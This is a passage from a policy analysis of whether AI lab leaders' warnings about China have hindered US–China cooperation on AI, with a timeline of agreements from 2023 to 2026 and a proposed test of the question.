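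Financial incentives also discourage restraint within America. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the American labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. AI stocks fell after the executives called for a slowdown. Martin adds that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, so a real slowdown would affect the whole economy. A president who likes a rising stock market would therefore have a reason to refuse a slowdown even without competition from China.

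Those who want a lead before cooperating, as Anthropic does, can reply that the rhetoric isn't crowding out any cooperation, because Beijing would not offer much until it needed to. The summit gives this view some support, since China agreed to the hotline while American chip controls were in force. The controls therefore don't prevent every kind of cooperation.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that America needs leverage but would use it differently. He argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI to get a deal that binds both sides. China would gain by signing because the threat would end. Under Amodei's plan, the chip controls stay whether or not China cooperates. The plan so far offers China only a safer world in return, and China would have to trust America's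 claim that safety was the purpose.

### What the timing shows about cause

Lab leaders' rhetoric doesn't appear to be the main thing discouraging cooperation between the two governments, because cooperation didn't decline as the rhetoric grew harsher.

| Date | What the governments did | What lab leaders had been saying about China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Both signed the Bletchley declaration | Altman had invited Chinese researchers to help make AI safe |
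| November 2024 | Both agreed on human control of nuclear weapons | Altman had called for a US-led coalition, and Amodei for an entente |
| February 2025 | China signed the Paris statement, and America refused | Amodei had just defended export controls |
| May 2026 | Both agreed to start a dialogue on AI | Anthropic published its case for a lead of 12 to 24 months during Trump's visit to Beijing |
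| September 2026 | Both agreed to an incident hotline | Amodei had written two weeks earlier that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger |

Cooperation followed the change of president and the state of trade relations more closely than it followed anything the executives wrote. The idea of a race also predates their essays. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Congress that America had to win the AI competition with China. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to all of China nearly two years before Altman's article on the coalition. Altman and Amodei may have strengthened a belief that officials already held.

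Five events are too few to rule out a smaller effect, and each of these agreements required only small concessions. The rhetoric could have prevented a more demanding deal on the pace of AI without affecting hotlines and declarations. Nobody can know what deal Trump and Xi might have discussed if American executives had spent the previous two years describing AI as a shared danger.

Researchers could run a closer test by showing the same safety proposal, with and without the warnings about China, to different groups of Chinese policy analysts and American congressional staff, and asking whether each group would support talks. The petition and Amodei's essay are close to such a pair, since both ask for international work on slowing AI and only the essay describes a Chinese lead as a danger. But they differ in too many other ways to serve as this test. The essay appeared after the OpenAI incident,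 asked for much more, and came from the head of a company that had banned Chinese customers.
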